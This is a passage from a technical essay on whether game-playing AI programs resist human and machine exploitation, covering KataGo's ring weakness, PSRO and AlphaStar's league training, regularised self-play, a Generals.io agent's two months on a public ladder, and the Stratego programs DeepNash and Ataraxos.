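The rule against early passing, which stopped the pass attack on KataGo, was a similar repair. Training on selected positions can also work if the dangerous lines are few enough. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost a game to Ryan Li, a professional, after misplaying a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. The researchers had not trained it on the collection of such positions that KataGo trains on. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game, and the transformer won.

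KataGo's misjudgement of rings is harder to repair because it comes from a general method of evaluating groups that the network learned from ordinary games. There are far too many possible rings to train on them all. Each example corrects the network on positions that it treats as similar, but these may not include rings that a person would consider almost identical. Developers also have no list they can use to check whether they have finished.

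The contrast with poker has limits. Libratus's repairs faced a much weaker test than KataGo's, because nobody trained an exploiter against Libratus after it was repaired. Poker programs have also had weaknesses that developers couldn't simply list, such as treating different hands as identical, and Libratus reduced those by searching during play. In Go, developers might write separate code to detect endangered rings, as they did for ladders, but they could do so only because an exploiter had already revealed the problem, and that code would not have helped against the gift attack.

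## Does training against many opponents cover the strategies humans will try?

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training only after an exploiter revealed the weakness. Developers can also train a program against a wide range of opponents before anyone attacks it. If the coverage explanation is right, programs trained this way should be harder to beat with a counter-strategy.

### From plain self-play to a population

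In plain self-play, a program trains only against its current self. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. At every stage, an opponent who knows its current strategy wins every round.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this cycle by responding to the average of all earlier strategies. A learner that starts with rock adds paper, so its average is half rock and half paper. The best response to that average is paper again, which wins half the rounds and ties the rest, so the average becomes one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors now each gain an average of a third of a point per round, so the learner can add scissors. After six strategies (one rock, two papers and three scissors), the best response gains an average of only a sixth of a point per round. To play the average, the learner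 picks one of its strategies at random before each game and follows it to the end.

Double oracle, an algorithm from 2003, chooses better weights for the strategies found so far. It treats them as the only moves in a smaller game, solves that game for an equilibrium, and adds the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the algorithm starts with only rock, the equilibrium is rock, so it adds paper. With rock and paper, paper never loses, so the equilibrium is always paper and the algorithm adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that, so the algorithm stops.

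The table shows how much a best response would win per round against each method. The fictitious play results are for a learner that breaks ties by picking the move it has used less.

| Strategies learned | Plain self-play | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |

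Double oracle finished first, but it was completely exploitable until it had every strategy it needed. A game like Go has far more than three strategies, and stopping early could leave a program exploitable, like the learner that knows only rock and paper.

In a large game, nobody can compute an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They called the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It works as follows:

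1. Start with a population that contains one policy, which plays at random.
2. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture, which stay fixed during the training.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

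The rule in step 3 determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

PSRO's final mixture is safe against every policy in its population, because PSRO computes the equilibrium over those policies. Its safety against other opponents depends on step 4. If a winning response exists but the network fails to learn it, the population will look complete even though the mixture can still be beaten.

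A policy trained against an equilibrium mixture also learns little about situations that the mixture never produces, and a human opponent may well produce them. To address this, Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the population at least a small probability of being the opponent, including those that the equilibrium would leave out. This widens the training, but only to opponents already in the population.

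PSRO has helped in at least one game with perfect information. Li and colleagues combined it with tree search in their Xiangqi program, which lost far fewer games to a trained exploiter than a version trained by ordinary self-play. But the PSRO version also beat the ordinary one in over 85% of their games. Stronger programs are usually harder to exploit, so the PSRO version's resistance may come partly from its general strength rather than from training against a wider range of opponents.

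### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar used a larger and more elaborate population to learn StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Each player picks one of three races with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the training system, which they call the league, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It contained 12 agents that learned continuously for 44 days. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new opponent, and the league ended up with almost 900 players.

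The 12 agents had three different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the agents that DeepMind planned to use against people. They tried to beat everyone in the league.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained only to beat the main agents.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against players from the whole history of the league. The other 15% were against old exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.

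For games against past players, the league preferred opponents that the agent found hard. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − *x*)^*p*

where a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time each but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Under fictitious play, the exploiter would be the opponent in 1% of games, and the agent could lose nearly all of them without much effect on its average. With *p* = 2, the exploiter would be the opponent in about 77% of games. The agent would have to learn to beat it.

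A new exploiter may lose nearly every game and have nothing to learn from. When a main exploiter won less than 20% of its games, the league often matched it against earlier, weaker copies of the main agents. The league weighted each copy by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the exploiter's chance of beating it, which favored evenly matched opponents.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it could look for new weaknesses. The league never reset the main agents, because they had to keep what they had learned.

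PSRO normally trains a new policy in each round, while the league's main agents kept learning throughout. According to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), a main agent also tries to beat every player in the league, while PSRO trains against a subset chosen using game theory.

### Did the league make AlphaStar harder to exploit?

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this system in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They measured average strength with an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

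Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the best alternative, an even mix of self-play and games against hard past opponents. That gap predicts a win rate of only about 53% for the mix. But self-play's lowest win rate against a past version of itself was 46%, compared with about 70% for the mix and both versions of fictitious play. Fictitious play reached an Elo of only 1,143, because many of its training games were against opponents it already beat.

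Adding exploiters also helped, raising the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. With a 284-point gap, the agent trained in the full league would be expected to win about 84% of games against the one trained without exploiters.

These tests don't show how AlphaStar would do against a person who had studied it. An agent can beat all its past versions and still lose to a strategy that none of them used. The Elo test also averages results across opponents, so a single opponent that always won would barely change the score.

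Vinyals and colleagues ran two checks that come closer to testing coverage. In the full league, the main exploiters' results got worse over time, which suggests that the main agents were leaving fewer openings. The researchers also trained separate agents to follow particular human strategies and kept those agents out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on, which is good evidence that the league prepared the main agents for some unfamiliar opponents. However, the strategies came from people playing other people and weren't designed to beat AlphaStar.

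The exploiters do seem to have added something different to the league. When *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* grouped 888 agents from the final league by their results against one another, specialised exploiters mostly fell into a separate group from the main agents. But there may still have been too few of them. Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations suggest that a population has to exceed a critical size before training stops cycling, and nobody knows that size for StarCraft II.

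### Learning from human games

Before joining the league, every AlphaStar agent learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded StarCraft games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. The agents therefore didn't have to discover strategies from scratch.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why self-play would struggle to find these strategies. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units might do better with aircraft, but it would have to build the right structures, produce the aircraft and control them skilfully, which takes thousands of correct steps. Its first clumsy attempts would lose, so training would steer it back to ground units. An exploiter trained from scratch would have the same difficulty.

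League training used penalties and rewards to keep the human strategies in use. Agents received a penalty when their choices differed from those of the version trained by imitation. The main agents also sometimes received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, for example by making the same first 20 units and buildings.

The researchers measured how much each step contributed, in the same simplified setting:

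| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Starting from imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Starting from imitation gave the largest gain. Reinforcement learning reached 1,020 points with it and only 149 without it, though 1,020 was just 84 points more than imitation alone had achieved. Penalizing the agent for moving away from human play added another 380 points, likely because without the penalty it quickly dropped most of the human strategies and improved at the few that were winning at the time.

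Human games gave AlphaStar some of the coverage that its own exploration couldn't. But those games show how people beat other people, and a strategy that beats an AI can be terrible against people. The ring attack on KataGo and the odd bet sizes that troubled Claudico both worked because of particular flaws in those programs, so ordinary human games would have contained few examples of either.

### Can self-play do as well without a population?

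In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that games with hidden information need these special methods. They suspected that ordinary self-play had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers hadn't tuned it properly.

The test used five games small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response. One was Liar's Dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations a player can face, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, the usual test for such methods.

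The researchers compared seven algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods, which play against themselves and raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The others were the original PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, a method based on counterfactual regret minimisation, and R-NaD, which DeepMind had developed for Stratego. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each with new random seeds, making 7,000 runs of ten million steps.

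None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. The neural version of fictitious play and R-NaD came close in some games, but the other two were mostly far behind. Exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a best response wins every game. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability was 0.99 or higher, and its best tenth of settings reached only 0.72 to 0.80. When the researchers checked their code for magnetic mirror descent, one of the policy-gradient methods, its estimated exploitability was about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one form of hidden Hex.

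PSRO did sometimes find an exact equilibrium in the other form of hidden Hex, where the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins. A program can therefore succeed in that game without mixing several strategies. This fits the rock-paper-scissors example, where double oracle was fully exploitable until it had all three moves.

### How regularisation keeps play varied

Plain self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because the learner commits completely to each new best response. Regularisation discourages this by adding a penalty to the training goal. Magnetic mirror descent uses two penalties:

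new policy = the policy with the highest value of [average result − *α* × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/*η*) × (distance from the current policy)]

The reference policy usually plays every action equally often, so the *α* term rewards the program for staying unpredictable. The *η* term limits how much the policy can change in one update. Other policy-gradient methods have similar terms, usually including a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the choices are.

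For example, with a strong entropy bonus (*α* = 1) and no limit on the size of updates, the best reply to a player who always chooses rock is 67% paper, 24% rock and 9% scissors, instead of paper every time. If the learner keeps replying to its latest strategy, the amount a perfect exploiter could win falls from 1 to 0.42, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. The learner's strategy still cycles, but it gets closer and closer to the equilibrium, and the learner doesn't need to store its old strategies.

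Rudolph and colleagues found that average exploitability was lowest when the entropy bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, so researchers who relied on those defaults would have seen self-play fail. This supports the suspicion that earlier comparisons were unfair.

But the results don't settle the question. Four of the five games are very similar. Some of the researchers had a stake in the outcome, since Samuel Sokota had helped develop magnetic mirror descent, and they acknowledge that readers should look closely at how they tuned the rival methods. They also tested only one method from each family, and PSRO has dozens of newer variants. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), for example, describes a variant that matched the original in Leduc hold'em while its exploitability fluctuated much less during training. The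 four specialised methods might also have caught up if they had trained for more than ten million steps.

The Generals.io agent shows that the approach can work in a larger game. Straka and colleagues trained it with an entropy bonus and no population, and it became the top player on the game's public ladder. It played using a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. They suggest that this average retains ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. At the end of training, the average was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest version, but that measures general strength, so their explanation remains a guess.

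Randomness in self-play covers fewer strategies in games that need long, coordinated plans. If a plan takes 20 unusual choices in a row and the program makes each with a probability of 10%, self-play would produce the whole plan about once in 10²⁰ games. This may be why self-play without human games worked in Generals.io, where armies consist of a single kind of unit, but failed in StarCraft II.

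### What exploiters miss

All these methods depend on a learning algorithm to produce the opponents. An exploiter improves by repeating whatever has already won it some games, so it can easily miss a winning plan whose early steps look bad. This may be why Timbers and colleagues' exploiter failed against the later versions of their chess program, even though those versions were still fairly weak.

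Better exploiters find more weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal and reports that these exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's. If so, the decline in AlphaStar's main exploiters was partly due to their own limits. An exploiter's starting point also affects what it finds. Tseng and colleagues trained exploiters against the same version of KataGo, and these found either the gift attack or a new kind of ring, depending on which earlier exploiter they started from.

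People play far fewer games than a program does in training, but they can work out why a program made a mistake and look for other positions where it would fail for the same reason. The professionals did this with Claudico's rounding of bets, and Pelrine adapted the ring attack to Leela Zero far better than the exploiter he learned it from.

But people also miss many weaknesses. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's ring weakness before a computer found it. A person who can learn from a good exploiter program is therefore a more dangerous opponent than the person or the program alone.

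Coverage is difficult to prove in advance unless the game is small enough for training to pass through every decision, as Cepheus's training did. In larger games, developers can keep some opponents out of training, as DeepMind did, and test the program against them. This test is most informative when those opponents come from a different source than the training opponents, such as people who have had months to study the program and can train their own exploiters. Developers can learn from any losses what the training missed, but even if the program wins, another group might have found a weakness.

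## How long have learned policies without search stayed ahead in real-time games?

AlphaStar's league training and the Generals.io agent's plain self-play are very different, but both programs choose actions directly from a network and can't correct a misjudgement by looking ahead. If programs needed search to stay dominant, people who kept playing against one of these should catch up fairly soon. The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when one unchanged network held first place on the public Generals.io ladder for two months. Earlier programs for real-time games also beat strong players, but people had only hours or days to look for their weaknesses.

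### Why these programs don't search

A chess engine chooses from about 35 moves and can often spend minutes on one. In StarCraft II, an action combines a command, the units that carry it out and a target on the map. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, had between 8,000 and 80,000.

Each action also covers very little time. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second and made about 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Looking ten seconds ahead would take 75 decisions. With only two options at each, a single character would have 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², possible action sequences, and there are ten characters on the map.

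Both sides act at the same time, so a search has to find how often to make each choice, as in poker. Much of the map is also hidden, so the exact position to search from is unknown.

Search also needs to simulate the game faster than real time. Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and OpenAI's training machines ran games at about half normal speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. Vinyals and colleagues say that learning a policy directly avoids the problems that imperfect models of the game cause for search.

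Some of these obstacles are smaller in Generals.io. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that plays more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU. On a laptop, their agent used about 32 milliseconds of each half-second turn, which left time to run the network about 14 more times. A better computer could run it far more often. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out search, but the hidden map and simultaneous moves still make it difficult.

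Training can teach a policy without search to estimate what it can't see. The Generals.io agent receives a record of the last enemy army seen in each hidden cell, and of how the opponent's total army and land changed over the last 512 turns. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network tended to focus on where the opponent's base was likely to be. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the base, this part focused on the correct block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They didn't establish whether the agent's moves depend on this focus.

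### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. The table shows results against people for OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, and a pair of agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III.

| Program | Opponents | Opportunity to adapt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
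| OpenAI Five | OG, the Dota 2 world champions | One match, April 2019 | Won 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams from the public | Four days, April 2019 | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |
| AlphaStar, early versions | Two professionals, TLO and MaNa | Five games each, December 2018 | Won 10–0 |
| AlphaStar, early version with a limited view | MaNa | One game, January 2019 | Lost |
| AlphaStar, final version | Players on the public ladder | 30 games with each race, anonymously | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
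| Quake III agents | Two professional games testers | 12 hours | Testers won 25%, with 6.3% drawn |

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Handwritten rules decided what its heroes bought. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had started. Excluding those games, it won 99%.

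Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit it. Only 29 teams beat it, and they won 42 games between them, so 13 of those wins came from teams that had already won. One team may have repeated a method that worked, or several teams may have won two or three times each. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five. Its 99.4% overall win rate is weak evidence that it was hard to exploit, because the average team played only two or three games and probably never looked for a weakness.

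The program also changed often before these games. Dota 2's publisher regularly alters the rules, and OpenAI adapted the existing network to each new version and continued training it. The last such change came eight days before the match with OG. Training ended on 22 April, the day after the public event closed, so the public may not have faced the same version throughout. We therefore can't tell from the result how well a frozen copy would have lasted.

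OpenAI Five was also far from the best possible play, even though it had beaten the best human team. After the event, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. The new agent needed about a fifth as much computation and won more than 98% of its games against the fully trained OpenAI Five.

The professionals had even less chance to adapt during AlphaStar's 10–0 run. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that TLO and MaNa faced 11 different agents in 11 games, so a weakness they noticed in one game might not exist in the next. TLO also played a race he didn't normally use.

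Speed probably mattered as well. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more actions per minute during fighting, while Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450, excluding repeated or unimportant commands. MaNa won the live game in January by exploiting AlphaStar's poor unit management. But that version had trained for only half as long and had to move a camera around the map as people do, so his win doesn't show that he could have beaten the earlier agents the same way.

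DeepMind then trained a new AlphaStar with a camera and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on the race it played, while TLO's was about 6,335. It reached the top league but wasn't superhuman, so it had no lead over the best players to lose.

The ladder test was also designed to keep opponents from adapting to AlphaStar, which played under anonymous accounts so that they wouldn't treat it differently from a person. Vinyals and colleagues stopped an earlier round of testing while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because its anonymity had broken down after 50 games. They acknowledge that their conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa thought a professional could still see AlphaStar's weaknesses.

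### Twelve hours against the Quake agents

The Quake experiment is smaller, but its developers did test whether people could adapt to the agents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents by having them play with and against one another. They then froze a pair of agents and had two professional games testers play against them continuously. The testers could talk freely during play. Games last five minutes, so the testers could have played up to about 140 games.

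After 12 hours of play, the testers won a quarter of their games against the agents. In a separate tournament, pairs of ordinary experienced players never beat a pair of agents. The testers did better either because they were stronger to begin with or because they had practised. They were still well behind when the test ended, but they had played only about as much as someone might in a long weekend.

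Faster reactions could explain much of the agents' lead. The agents responded to an opponent who had just appeared in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. They also hit 80% of their shots, while people hit 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people.

### How the Generals.io agent learned

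Generals.io is played on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Each player starts with a base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other player's. On every turn, a player may move units from one cell to a neighbouring one, sending either half of them or all but one. When armies meet, they cancel out one for one. Each general and captured castle produces a unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each ordinary cell a player owns gains one. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and units, including those hidden from the other player.

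Both sides get one move per turn, so the agent can't win by acting more often than a person, as AlphaStar may have done. Deciding quickly still helps the agent.

Straka and colleagues trained the agent, a transformer, for seven days on four GPUs. The version they used on the ladder had learned from about 40 billion turns, which would take more than 600 years to play at the game's normal speed. They used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that evaluates each move against the network's own value estimate and limits how far one update can change the policy. If a good move has a probability of 10%, for example, the method gives no further reward for raising it above 12% in that update.

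A random player almost never finds the opposing general, so at first nearly every game would have ended without a winner. The researchers therefore started with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the gap in five stages until it matched the real game. They also trained on only the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions, because many moves came from games that were already nearly decided. In their tests, this halved the time per round of training.

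After every round of training, the researchers updated the running average of weights that the agent used on the ladder:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

Early in training, averaging the weights made the agent weaker, because the average still contained much of the untrained network. From about the 4,000th round on, the averaged version was always stronger than the one with the latest weights, by 65 Elo points on average. The agent learned without human games, using only wins and losses against its current self, whereas OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself and received handwritten rewards for things such as collecting resources.

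### Two months on the ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the same version of the agent played on the public two-player ladder under two account names. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. The table shows its results against human opponents, grouped by their rating at the time.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
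|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or above | 158 | 110 | 70% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 80% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88% |

Low-rated players may have won 12% of games without finding a weakness. The site's rating is a cautious estimate of skill that rises as a player completes more games, so a strong player with a new account can have a low rating. A player may also get lucky with the map or with a guess about where the hidden general is.

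Straka and colleagues counted the Generals.io agent's games against the two highest-rated humans up to 20 September. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu 32–18, leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. At 512 visits, KataGo leads the top-ranked human Go player by more than 600 points, so a much smaller discovery would let humans draw level with the Generals.io agent.

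The size of the lead also depends on the rating method. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games on the ladder in those two months, using six versions of two rating systems. The agent came first in all six. The estimated chance that another player was at least as strong was at most 6% in five versions, but 25% in an Elo version that gives much more weight to recent games.

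### Did opponents do better with practice?

Mithraaaa had the best opportunity to learn, winning 65 of 249 games (26%) during the two months and then two of seven against the same version. Shimatetsu won 17 of 42 during the two months and one of eight later, all in September. Together, the two players' win rate went from 28% to 20%, so there is no sign that they were catching up. But with only 15 later games, their true win rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

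The paper doesn't break down the 249 games by date. A breakdown would be a better test, because Mithraaaa could have improved during the two months without the total showing it. Straka and colleagues released the replays, so anyone could check.

The weekly standings don't show opponents closing the gap either. The agent led the next-best account by an average of about 6 points in the first five weeks and 15 in the last five. The wider lead doesn't mean its opponents got worse, because a player's rating falls by about a point a day after two days without playing, and the second-placed player kept changing. But the agent's rating was highest in the final week, and it should have dropped if a counter-strategy had spread widely among the players.

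Among players who faced the agent at least ten times during the two months, none won more games than they lost, and the best record was nine wins in 21 games. Mithraaaa, shimatetsu and Kongbai accounted for half of the agent's 201 losses, but they also played 37% of its games. These results look like strong players winning through skill rather than one person discovering a trick. They are very different from Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a Go program.

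A smaller weakness would be harder for players to notice. Mithraaaa would have needed about 80 games to confirm, from results alone, that a new idea had raised a 26% win rate to 40%. Only Mithraaaa and Kongbai played the agent that many times.

### How hard did anyone try to beat it?

Players on the ladder had little reason to develop a counter-strategy. No one offered a prize for beating the agent, and it played in fewer than one in a hundred ranked games, so most players would have gained more by improving against everyone else. Mithraaaa met the agent often enough to make a specific plan worth developing, but there is no record of whether Mithraaaa was looking for one or playing normally.

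The agent's record is still evidence that a program can stay ahead of the best players for hundreds of games without searching or receiving updates. But the agent's exploitability had not been measured, and its opponents weren't the determined attackers that a strong test would need.

There is also some reason to expect weaknesses. Straka and Schmid gave an earlier Generals.io agent extra rewards during training because self-play without them had produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent trained for much longer and may no longer have this problem, but its win rate against people can't confirm that, just as KataGo's win rate didn't reveal its weakness with rings.

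Straka and colleagues don't report training an exploiter against their agent. Training one should take fairly little effort and computation, since the simulator and training code are public and even an exploiter that used as much computation as the agent would need only four GPUs for a week.

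## Does search at play time protect a program when information is hidden?

The Generals.io agent led its ladder without looking ahead, but nobody has tested whether adding search would make it harder for people to beat. Research on Stratego comes closer to that comparison. DeepMind's Stratego program played almost entirely from its network. Another group later built one that searches before every move and, in a smaller version of the game, tested it against the same champion with and without search.

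### Why hidden pieces make it harder to look ahead

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10×10 board, then the players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

Suppose a player moves a hidden piece next to a piece that both sides know is the opponent's Colonel. The hidden piece might be the Marshal, which would beat the Colonel, or a Scout, which would lose to it. Say that capturing a Scout gains the opponent 1 point, losing the Colonel costs 4, and retreating costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the piece is a Scout, the opponent should attack when

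*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 > −1

which is true when *p* is above 60%. Threatening the Colonel with a Scout therefore works only if the player would make the same threat often enough with the Marshal. A program can't value the move by considering only the piece it actually has, because the opponent's best reply depends on what the program would have done with other pieces.

In Stratego, a chess-style search would never bluff with a Scout, because it would assume the opponent could see what the piece was. Poker programs avoid this mistake by computing a strategy for every hand that either player could hold, as Libratus did when it responded to unusual bets. This is feasible in two-player hold'em, where each player has 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) concluded that the tree search used in earlier games didn't scale well enough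 for Stratego. Gabriele Farina, who later helped build a Stratego program that does search, also thought the poker techniques couldn't scale to the game, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

### DeepNash and the opponents who wait

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego entirely from self-play. Its training method, R-NaD, reduces a player's reward for choosing a move more often than a reference policy does, and increases it when the opponent does so. This makes the two sides settle on a stable policy instead of cycling. That policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that these steps lead to a Nash equilibrium, but DeepNash's neural network only approximates the calculations in the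 proof. Computing a best response is intractable in Stratego, so they couldn't measure how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium.

The trained network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders, and an opponent could exploit this by avoiding battles and making neutral moves until the program blundered. For example, a program that blunders on 0.2% of its moves has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 500 moves.

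Perolat and colleagues fixed most of this by removing moves with a probability below 3%. They also added a check that looked two moves ahead and rejected moves that seemed bad even under favourable assumptions about the hidden pieces. The check was the only search DeepNash used, and it affected less than 1.5% of its turns in games against people. It didn't significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy without it, but it seemed to prevent some mistakes DeepNash had made against humans, so tests against copies can miss weaknesses that matter against people.

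In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and placed third in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who built the later program, argue that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 players appear in its final ranking for that year. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. These criticisms come from rivals, but later results support them. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

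### How Ataraxos searches

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues first described the later program, Ataraxos, in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Nature published the study in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

Ataraxos has three networks. One arranges the pieces before the game, and another, about the size of the Generals.io agent's network, chooses moves and estimates who will win. The third, a belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, where the true identity of every piece is available for training. It predicts the pieces one at a time, each based on its earlier predictions, so it won't predict that the opponent has two Marshals.

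Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network. With 25 legal moves, it samples about 40 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement. After that first move, the move network plays both sides for 39 more moves. This adds up to about 1,000 short games.
3. It averages the network's value estimates for the final positions to get one value for each legal move.
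4. It uses these values to adjust the move network's probabilities, then picks a move at random from the adjusted probabilities.

The last step uses magnetic mirror descent, the same method that keeps self-play from cycling. If *q* is a move's estimated value on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), *π* is the move network's probability for it and *r* is its probability under a reference policy that moves pieces at random, then

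new probability ∝ (e^*q* × *r*^*α* × *π*^*β*)^(1/(*α* + *β*))

Ataraxos uses *α* = 0.002 and *β* = 0.02. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, and the reference policy treats them equally. If the search finds that B is better by 0.02, or one percentage point of winning chance, the probability of B rises from 30% to about 53%. If B is better by 0.1, the probability rises to about 98%. Ataraxos therefore departs sharply from its learned policy when the search finds a large advantage for another move, and otherwise stays close to it.

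This approach avoids computing what Ataraxos would do with every other arrangement of its pieces. The search changes only the current decision and assumes that both sides will otherwise play as they did in self-play. That assumption becomes less accurate as the new policy moves further from the old one, which is one reason to limit the change. At the end of training, *α* had also fallen to about 0.002, but the equivalent of *β* was 0.1, so Ataraxos takes larger steps during a game than it did in training. Sokota and colleagues consider the larger steps safe because the search estimates each move's value more accurately, and changing one decision doesn't affect the network's play elsewhere.

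The belief network predicts how Ataraxos would have arranged its own pieces, but a human may arrange them very differently. To help with unfamiliar opponents, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard way to keep a network from relying too heavily on details of its training data.

### Ataraxos against the champions

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, had more reason and more time to look for weaknesses than DeepNash's opponents on Gravon. He had three weeks to study Ataraxos, which he knew was frozen, and he earned $1,000 for taking part plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 of the 20 games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

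Sokota and colleagues calculate that an evenly matched program would do at least this well in fewer than one in 3,800 such series. The calculation treats the games as independent, although Niemeijer could change his approach between them. The margin is still convincing evidence that Ataraxos was stronger, but 20 games gave Niemeijer little opportunity to test an idea repeatedly in a game with so much luck and variety.

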